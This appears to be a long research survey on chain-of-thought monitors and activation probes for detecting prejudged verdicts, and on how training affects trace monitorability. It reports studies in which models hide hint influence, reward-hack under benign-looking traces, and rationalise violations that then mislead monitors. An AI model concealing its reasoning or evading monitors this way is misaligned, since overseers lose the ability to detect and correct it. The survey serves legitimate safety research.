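Resistant cases are easy to identify because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned cases both end in the hinted answer and differ only in what the model would have said without the hint. A monitor has to infer this because neither the prompt nor the trace records it.

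"Motivated" means only that the model changed its answer, which can be reasonable after an expert's hint. The problem is presenting the answer as independent work, so for the expert and metadata hints the researchers dropped every trace containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The monitor's results therefore apply to traces that don't openly mention the hint, and it would presumably do better on a normal mix of traces that do and don't mention it.

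The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small model. It received the prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint, and had to judge whether the tested model would probably have answered differently without the hint. The probes read the tested model's activations either just before the trace or at its end. The probes at the end clearly outperformed the monitor for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and did slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes before the trace did about as well as the monitor, although the monitor had the full trace and the answer.

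The probes had an advantage in this comparison because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate one for each combination of model, test and hint, using hundreds or thousands of questions, while the monitor saw no labelled examples. A user who doesn't know what kind of cue to expect couldn't train such a probe.

A larger problem for both methods is that motivated answers will usually be wrong and aligned answers will usually be right, because every option gets a hint. Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly without a hint and is equally likely to follow any hint that contradicts its answer. Then 75% of its aligned answers are correct, but only about 8% of its motivated ones are. A monitor that flagged every wrong answer would have a hit rate of 92%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and an AUC of about 0.83, without detecting whether the hint influenced the answer. Models may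 follow correct hints more readily, which would weaken this shortcut. The study doesn't establish what its probes rely on or whether models process correct hints differently.

The shortcut would fail on real sources. A good news agency is usually right, so many source-first verdicts that favour it will be correct.

### Detection before the trace begins

A probe used for early warning runs before the model has answered, so it has to distinguish motivated cases from all the others, including resistant ones. The AUC on this task ranged from 65% to 82% across models, tests and kinds of hint. A probe at the lower end is too weak to judge a single verdict, but it could help decide which verdicts to examine more closely.

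Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on general exam questions with an expert's hint, probe accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% by the end. They take this U shape as a sign that the model returns to the hint as it nears its answer, even when the trace never mentions the hint.

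Because of the dip, a probe placed halfway through the trace could miss the hint. The dip doesn't mean that the model had lost the hint, which stays in the prompt throughout. The rise at the end doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model, because the probes could identify the hinted option even when the model had not followed it.

### Influences that leave little to read

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave the monitor more help. They slipped irrelevant details into four kinds of task and checked whether seven reasoning models changed their behaviour. In the rating task, for example, the prompt might mention that the grader's boss had written the essay. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read each trace, having been told exactly which detail to look for. The table shows its hit rate multiplied by one minus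 its false-alarm rate, which is the square of the G-mean:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 0.16 |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 0.49 |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the position of earlier answers | 0.18 |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 0.81 |

On the everyday choices, the monitor detected only 16% of the changes. Its score was also 0.16, so it must have raised very few false alarms, and the score was low because it missed most of the changes.

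Instructions meant to reduce bias made detection harder. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added system prompts like those a developer might use to keep a model focused on relevant factors. The details still changed the models' choices, but the monitor's detection rate on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%. Telling a model to "judge only the evidence" could likewise remove a publisher's name from its traces without removing the name's effect, so developers should check such an instruction with a source swap.

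Monitors can miss what influenced an answer even when the model needed its trace to reach it. Bürger and colleagues tested this on difficult medical diagnoses, keeping only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the model almost never said so in its traces. Some researchers had expected monitors to work well in such cases because the answer can't predate the reasoning, but the model could still take in the patient's sex without writing about it.

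Monitors detect an influence more often when the model has to reason before the influence can affect its choice. In one version of the everyday choices, Duzan and Cooper Stickland split the detail into a chain of facts, such as which company operates an airline and which contractor that company uses. The model had to connect the facts before the detail could affect its choice, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. A familiar publisher's name can affect a judgment without such reasoning, so it is probably among the influences that are hardest for monitors to detect.

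### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

A monitor must also resist the argument it is reading. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers to a set of factual questions and got only 23.2% right. These are the judges' error rates, recalculated as shares of the wrong and the correct answers:

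| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning made the two weaker judges much more likely to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to catch errors they had missed, but Claude also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Claude's accuracy still rose from 76% to 84% because most of the answers were wrong. Rejecting correct answers at that rate would cause more errors on a set where most answers were correct.

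Even the stronger judges accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, which Tu and colleagues attribute to its polish. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when placed at the end. The judges evidently responded to how well the text flowed, and particularly to how it opened.

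These judges assessed correctness rather than prejudgment, and they had to answer without reasoning themselves. The weakness still matters here because a model that settles on a verdict early may write a smooth argument for it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) raises a similar concern that monitors that score each step may reward fluent text written after the answer is fixed, and reinforcement learning can produce traces that mislead monitors further.

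In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight monitors the correct answers, and balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the share of sound traces that the monitor passes) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Almost all of the benefit came from traces with wrong answers, where the hit rate rose by 30 percentage points, mostly because the monitors flagged conclusions that didn't match the answers they were given. There was no evidence of improvement on traces that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

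Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors a false "correct answer" that contradicted a sound trace. The monitors flagged such traces 58 percentage points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the supposed error in a step midway through the reasoning. They had accepted a conclusion on trust and then found a fault to support it, which is the behaviour a prejudgment monitor is supposed to catch. Designers should therefore be cautious about giving such a monitor an answer key, a reliability rating for the source or their own opinion of the verdict.

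### Checking every few sentences

The monitors so far read a finished trace. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, built one that works while the model is still writing, and that looks for sycophancy. It reads activations instead of text, so it is really a repeated probe. After every third sentence-ending mark, it averages the activations over the last five tokens and calculates a "sycophantic drift score":

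score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the averaged activation, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. The score runs from 0 to 1. When it exceeds 0.5, the system pushes the model's activations away from the sycophantic pattern, with a stronger push for higher scores.

To get training examples, Hu and colleagues put misleading cues into 500 questions and had GPT-4o extract typical sycophantic and non-sycophantic passages from the early, middle and late parts of the responses. They found that whole sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses had similar activations, but that the activations for short passages were much easier to tell apart. A few deferential sentences are easily lost in a long trace, so monitors that read text might also do better judging one passage at a time.

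The probes classified more than 80% of new passages correctly at the middle and later layers of a 4-billion-parameter model. Those passages came from the same extraction process, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system detects sycophancy in ordinary traces.

Most of the evidence concerns how well the system corrects the model. The system raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38% to 44% on a set of moral questions where a user or a professor suggested a wrong answer. Across all cues and tests, it ranked first or second among five methods on 33 of 48 measures. It also beat a version that corrected the model without monitoring it, so the monitor's scores were apparently of some use in deciding when to intervene.

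In the main illustration, a Stanford professor has supposedly said that selling drugs in a prison is not clearly wrong. The model repeatedly concludes that it is wrong, looks for a reason the professor might have, and finally writes that the professor may be mistaken but that it will go with his or her answer. The system highlights these sentences, but anyone reading the trace would notice them too. Because GPT-4o chose the training passages for agreement-seeking language, the probe may have learned to recognise sentences that sound deferential. Only about a fifth of Duszenko's sycophantic anchors openly sided with the user, so such a probe could miss many of the rest.

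### How many flags are right

A monitor with a good score can still be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts, of which the source drove 100. An invented monitor catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-driven | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not source-driven | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

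The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, which gives a G-mean of 0.8. Yet only 80 of the 260 flags are right:

80 / 260 ≈ 31%

If a test set contained 500 prejudged verdicts and 500 that were not prejudged, the same monitor would make 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. Researchers often test monitors on sets where the fault is common, and the share of correct flags on those sets doesn't carry over to settings where the fault is rare.

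The share of source-driven verdicts varies widely between models. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, a false "verified source" changed 0.6% of one model's correct answers and 88% of another's. At similar rates, about 2% of the hypothetical monitor's flags would be correct for the first model and about 97% for the second.

When the fault is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. In the example, if the monitor still catches 80 cases, it can wrongly flag at most 20 of the 900 other verdicts for 80% of its flags to be correct. That is a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

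The flags are still useful for deciding which verdicts to review first, because a flagged verdict is source-driven 31% of the time and an unflagged one about 3% of the time. A flag alone isn't enough to accuse a model of prejudging a particular report.

### Raw traces and summaries

Many users never see the trace itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says no setting returns the raw trace. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off by default. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning but lets developers request a summary, according to *Reasoning models*. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese guide to thinking in its Gemini models, says the reasoning comes as a summary that may be empty, together with an encrypted signature. DeepSeek's service does return the reasoning text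 alongside the answer, according to *Thinking Mode*.

Access to reasoning traces has also changed. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return summaries. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could therefore measure where Claude 3.7 Sonnet first took a side in its reasoning, but an outside researcher who repeated the measurement on a current Claude model would be measuring the summary.

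Even a good summary of a reasoning trace often leaves out the details that show prejudgment. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the raw text helps prevent misuse. But shortening the text changes the position of the first stance, and a single remark that the agency is reliable may disappear from several pages of reasoning. A summary can also fix an argument that didn't follow, or put the conclusion after the reasons when the model wrote it first. Such reordering could hide a pattern that *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports in 9 of 18 hidden Claude Opus 4.8 traces on maths problems, where the model stated the answer before deriving it.

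In the invented Alder Street trace that accepts the report, the model questions the counter but never the agency. A fair summary might be:

> Compared the agency's report with the city's traffic count, considered possible errors, and judged the report probably true.

This is entirely accurate, but it doesn't show that the scrutiny was uneven, so a monitor reading it would have no reason to flag it.

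Researchers who have only summaries also can't run some of the tests described earlier, such as cutting a trace after each sentence or resampling from the middle of it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor read summaries for Claude models and full traces for the other models, so differences between the two groups could come from the summaries as well as from the models. A provider can run a monitor on the raw text, so its results may differ from those of a customer whose monitor reads only summaries.

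### Using flags to choose cases for source swaps

Source swaps are more reliable than monitors, which are often wrong, but they take more compute because they need many runs. A sensible way to combine them would be to use the monitor's flags to choose which verdicts to test with source swaps. No published study appears to have tested this combination for source-first judgment.

In the base-rate example, the researcher would take all 260 flagged verdicts and a random 200 of the unflagged ones. They would run each prompt in four versions, pairing the original source and a contrasting one with both the original evidence and the reversed evidence. Running each version ten times would take 18,400 runs, compared with 40,000 for all 1,000 verdicts. Reversing the evidence helps to show whether the source had more influence than it deserved.

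If the swaps worked perfectly, they would reveal 80 source-driven cases in the flagged group and about 26 in a random group of the same size. The unflagged sample would show how much the monitor misses. With the invented monitor, about 5 of the 200 should be source-driven. If the monitor caught only 16 of the 100 cases and raised no false alarms, much like the one that read traces about everyday choices, about 17 would be. Without this sample, a researcher who saw no flags could wrongly conclude that the model never prejudges.

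The swaps would measure how strongly the source affects the model's verdicts on a given report. But as Bürger and colleagues point out, the swaps couldn't prove that the source caused the flagged verdict. The researcher should therefore report a rate for each prompt, such as "true" in 9 of 10 runs for the agency and 3 of 10 for the blog.

If a provider shows no trace, the researcher can pick the verdicts at random and run the same swaps, which need only the final answers.

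## What training pressure does to the evidence in traces

A developer whose monitor keeps flagging source-driven verdicts will probably want to train the model to stop giving them. The training might reduce the number of flags by teaching the model to weigh the evidence properly, or by changing only what the model writes about the evidence.

Developers usually do this kind of training with reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Three kinds of reward could affect traces:

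- An outcome-only reward scores the final answer and ignores the trace. A trace that never mentions the source then earns as much as one that does, provided the answers are the same.
- A reward may teach behaviour that later instructions forbid. The model may then write reasons why the behaviour was allowed after all.
- A reward may score the trace itself. Traces then come to look the way the scoring rule prefers, whatever is causing the verdicts.

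### Rewarding only the final answer

Training may change a model's traces even when the reward ignores them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that largely the same internal machinery produces the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers look good to a scorer may change the traces too. There is some evidence that this happens. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that Hadida and colleagues found that rewards based only on outputs can make traces less revealing, even on tasks outside the training.

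Outcome-only training can also make traces more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. At intervals, they tested whether a monitor could tell from the traces when a planted hint had changed an answer. The monitor's score was the square of the G-mean, so 1 is perfect. These are the average gains:

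| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the largest improvement at any point in the first 300 steps and so partly reflects chance. However, one of the models became much harder to monitor on coding questions after training on science questions.

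Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt. They don't think the answers came to depend more on the traces. A model may therefore mention a publisher more often after such training without reasoning any differently about it.

Results from the largest models have become less encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models of the time had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document published with the model, reported substantially lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces during training.

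Much of the drop came from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long traces of similar length, the gap largely closed for most tests. It remained in a test that added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces contained what looked like an independent rationale.

That test is close to a source cue, since the model learns both a view and who holds it. Oddly, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's study of hints, the traces acknowledged the hints much more often than the answers did, so a monitor for source-first judgment should read both traces and answers.

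Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for causes of such declines at OpenAI. They measured how well models perform without a trace and how well they can control what their traces look like. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give models more control over their traces. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

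The UK's AI Security Institute similarly reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it anticipated.

### A judge that learned to favour one author

The experiment closest to source-first judgment also used an outcome-only reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models to compare pairs of responses, one written by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. They chose pairs that people had liked equally and randomized the order. Each judge had to divide one point between the two responses. One trace refers to the response "labeled as written by Gemini", so the prompts apparently named the model that wrote each response.

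Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of each judge with a fair reward and another with a biased one. If g is the share of the point that goes to Gemini, the rewards are:

fair reward = 1 − |g − 0.5|

biased reward = 1 − |g − 0.9|

A verdict counted as biased if g was above 0.7, and so closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. With the fair reward, none of the judges' verdicts were biased. With the biased reward, 100% of verdicts were biased for two of the models and 93% for the third.

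The traces rarely mentioned this preference. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 is perfect. It did no better than a weaker monitor because the traces contained so little to detect. Many traces ended with the lopsided score, so a reader could see which response the judge preferred but not that the author's name had decided it.

These judges learned to favour Gemini from the reward, though nobody had rewarded them for hiding anything. They discussed the comparison in their traces because the prompt instructed them to make one.

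Every training pair rewarded the same preference, so the training was more extreme than a developer is likely to use by accident. Gemini and Claude may also write in recognizably different styles, and the judges could have learned to favour the style as well as the name. Swapping the labels while leaving the responses unchanged would distinguish a preference for the name from a preference for the style.

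Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the traces more revealing. They had another model examine high- and low-scoring responses and guess what the reward favoured. In a new round of training, they added this guess to the prompt for half the responses, then trained the judge to produce those responses without seeing the guess. The monitor's scores on the judging task rose to between 0.25 and 0.52, and the preference for Gemini began to appear openly in the traces. But all three judges still favoured Gemini in 100% of their verdicts.

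### When instructions conflict with earlier training

Yan and Hewitt's biased judges mostly left their preference out of their traces. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the models had to discuss principles that opposed what they had learned, and they learned to explain the conflict away.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, in five settings:

| Setting | Training rewarded | Later principles called for |
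|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Safe | Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Now | Recommending a larger, later payoff | Recommending an immediate payoff |
| Later | Recommending an immediate payoff | Recommending a larger, later payoff |

Each setting had about 230 training prompts and 60 test prompts. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and Howe and Carroll trained it toward the best-scoring ones and away from the worst-scoring ones.

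As training went on, the model followed the written principles less often in all five settings. It also did more to make its choices seem consistent with them. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff and argued that it might not need the larger one in a year. The effect appeared whether training had favoured risk or safety, so a general preference for risk can't explain it.

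To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the request and the trace, then rate the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The ratings rose over the course of training. One of the researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale, matching Gemini's score exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. When scores of 1 and 2 were counted as genuine and the rest as motivated, kappa was 0.80, which is strong agreement. But all 50 traces came from one late round of one setting, so this doesn't show how well Gemini rated traces from other rounds and settings.

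Howe and Carroll then tested whether the traces misled a small monitor, a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training. The monitor judged whether each response followed the principles, once with the trace and once with only the final answer. They counted the cases where it correctly identified a violation without the trace but approved the same response after reading the trace. These cases became more common in all five settings as training progressed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, it made this error on only 0 to 2 of about 60 responses, regardless of how long the training had lasted.

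The trace led the small monitor to excuse more violations as training went on, partly because the model broke the principles more often. The share of violations excused this way would be more informative than the number. The number also leaves out any violations the monitor caught only because it read the trace, so it doesn't show whether reading traces did more harm than good.

A stronger monitor seems to solve most of the problem here, but Howe and Carroll argue that running one on every response would cost too much. Having a small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger one wouldn't necessarily help, because if the trace leads the small monitor to misjudge a response as acceptable, it won't pass that response on.

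Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on a single small model, and every training example conflicted with the later principles. They ask whether a dataset in which only 5% of examples conflict would have a similar effect. When they dropped the instruction to state a preferred answer first and told the model only to follow the principles, it complied more often, but compliance still declined over training in most settings.

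A similar conflict could arise with sources. Suppose training rewards a model for correct verdicts, and a national news agency is nearly always right. The model learns to side with the agency, and then a user tells it to judge the Alder Street report only on the traffic counts. The model might find fault with the traffic counter until the evidence seemed to support the agency. This is an inference by analogy with Howe and Carroll's results, since they didn't test source cues.

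### Rewarding or penalizing the trace itself

An obvious remedy for bad reasoning in traces is to penalize the traces that contain it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and lowered the reward when a monitor found an intention to cheat in the trace.

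With a small amount of this training, the model became more capable and cheated less. With too much, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the result as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) with "benign-looking traces". A developer who tracked only the monitor's flags would see steady improvement.

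The same could happen if a developer penalized sentences such as "The agency is reliable, so the report is probably true." The model might give less weight to the agency, or it might leave the sentence out. Banning publishers' names would be a particularly poor idea. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also cites a study by McCarthy and colleagues in which penalizing specific strings of text led to encoded reasoning.

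Rewarding good traces has had mixed results. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that directly rewarding a monitor's judgments can bring limited improvements, or improvements that only that monitor can detect. Its own method does without a monitor. The training rewards traces that are informative about the model's output, which it measures by mutual information:

information = H(answer) − H(answer | trace)

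H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the trace, and the second is what remains afterwards.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the method improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. So training pressure on traces doesn't always make them less informative, and its effect depends heavily on the reward.

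This reward makes the verdict easier to predict from the trace, but it wouldn't necessarily expose source-first judgment. If "true" and "false" are equally likely, the uncertainty about the verdict is 1 bit. A trace ending in "so the report is probably true" removes nearly all of that uncertainty, whether or not it mentions the agency.

### What laboratories say about their training

AI companies know that training on reasoning traces can make the traces less trustworthy. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Korbak, Carroll and Baker referred to the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. Optimization pressure is any training signal that rewards a model, directly or indirectly, for traces that look a certain way. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued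 to avoid training on the model's traces.

Both companies have nevertheless exposed traces to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as well as some for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because of unclear priorities within the company rather than a technical fault.

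During part of the training of several recent OpenAI models, the scoring models could see the reasoning traces of the responses they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the scorer that could see traces handled 1.5% of responses. OpenAI found that seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that monitorability stayed about the same over that part of training.

An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found this evidence fairly reassuring. Its author estimated that it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error would otherwise have caused. But an average score could miss the loss of something that traces rarely mention. In the review's hypothetical example, a model refers to a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected responses and gets a lower reward each time. That would be only

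1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all its responses, or 15 in a million, yet the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Admissions that a source decided the verdict could presumably disappear in the same way if they were rare and cost the model reward.

Redwood Research suggests catching such errors by changing only the trace in a sample of responses and seeing whether the reward changes. This is much like a source swap, but it tests the scoring rule instead of the model.

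Traces can become less informative even when developers avoid putting direct pressure on them. OpenAI reported no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, but they still became less monitorable. Developers also train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit habits from traces affected by an earlier error. A company's statement that it doesn't train on traces helps assess one risk, but researchers studying source-first judgment still need to check the traces against behaviour.

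### Rewarding evidence before source

A developer who wanted to prevent source-first judgment might reward traces that discuss the evidence before the source. No published study appears to have tested such a reward, so its effects can only be inferred.

The main worry is that a model could earn the reward just by rearranging its sentences. Here is the earlier invented trace that accepts the Alder Street report, with the evidence moved to the front:

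> The counter logged 9,100 vehicles that day, but counters sometimes malfunction, so the count is not conclusive. The agency has a good record on transport stories and would have checked with the city. The claim is probably true.

This version would get the full reward for order, although the model dismisses the count as easily as it did in the original. The other invented trace, in which the model first trusted the agency and then changed its conclusion because of the count, would get no reward for order, even though it shows better judgment.

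Adding a reward for correct verdicts would help only if the training examples distinguished the two kinds of judge. Suppose the agency is right in 95 of 100 examples. A model that always sides with the agency gets 95% of the verdicts right, and a model that weighs the evidence perfectly can score at most 5 points more. Both can earn the full reward for order. To favour the second model more strongly, the developer would need more examples where a reliable source is wrong and the evidence shows it.

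The reward could still help, since writing about the traffic count first might give the count more influence on the rest of the trace. The evidence for this is weak, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results don't show that models judge more carefully when they explain first.

Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a source-first model on the same claims, rewarding only one for discussing the evidence first. They would then vary the source and the evidence for each copy, as in the earlier traffic-count example. If the rewarded copy discusses the evidence first but its verdicts respond to the source and the evidence just as the other copy's do, the reward has changed only the order of the words. If its verdicts respond less to the source and more to the evidence than the other copy's do, the reward has changed the judgment too.

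### Rewarding equal verdicts

Rearranging a trace can't satisfy a reward that depends on the verdicts under two different names. For example, a developer could present each report once from the agency and once from the blog, and calculate

reward = 1 − |P(true, agency) − P(true, blog)|

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the report being true. In the earlier example, the source-first model would score about 0.44 and the model that gives the evidence full weight about 0.74. The reward ranks those two correctly. But a model that ignores the source completely would score 1, and so would one that calls every report true.

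Adding a reward for accuracy rules out the second of these, but the pressure to ignore the source remains. The cost depends on how strong the other evidence is. Suppose half of all claims come from a good source, whose claims are true 80% of the time, and half from a poor one, whose claims are true 20% of the time. The other evidence is independent of the source, and multiplies the odds of a claim by the factor shown or divides them by it. The table compares the best possible judge with the best judge that must give the same verdict under either name:

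| Strength of the other evidence | Accuracy using source and evidence | Accuracy with equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 80% | 50% |
| 2 (weak) | 80% | 67% |
| 10 (strong) | 91% | 91% |

When the evidence is strong, rewarding a model for giving the same verdict whichever source is named doesn't make its verdicts less accurate, because the best judge would follow the evidence anyway. It does make the model's probabilities less accurate, because a well-supported claim deserves more confidence when it comes from a good source than from a poor one. When the evidence is weak or absent, the reward makes the model ignore the source, which is the most useful information it has.

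The reward is safest for labels that shouldn't affect the judgment. Germani and Spitale found that an author's nationality could change how far models agreed with a statement, and a developer could reasonably reward equal ratings there. But the examples should also include cases that deserve unequal ratings. Yan and Hewitt's fair reward gave the most credit for a tie, which was correct for every pair they used. When they had a model infer the rule from the scored responses, its answer was a preference for ties "regardless of response quality". A judge that learned this rule would avoid favouring Gemini, but it would also rate a good response and a bad one as equal.

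When sources really differ in reliability, it might be better to train the model to give the separate ratings that Loi recommends: how well the evidence supports the claim, how reliable the source is, and how probable the claim is overall. The developer would reward equal ratings under both names only for the evidence rating, with an exception for evidence that the source itself supplied, and would reward the overall probability for accuracy.

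A model could still learn to write equal ratings for the evidence and then ignore them in its verdict. So developers would need to vary the source and the evidence after training and check the final probabilities as well as the ratings.
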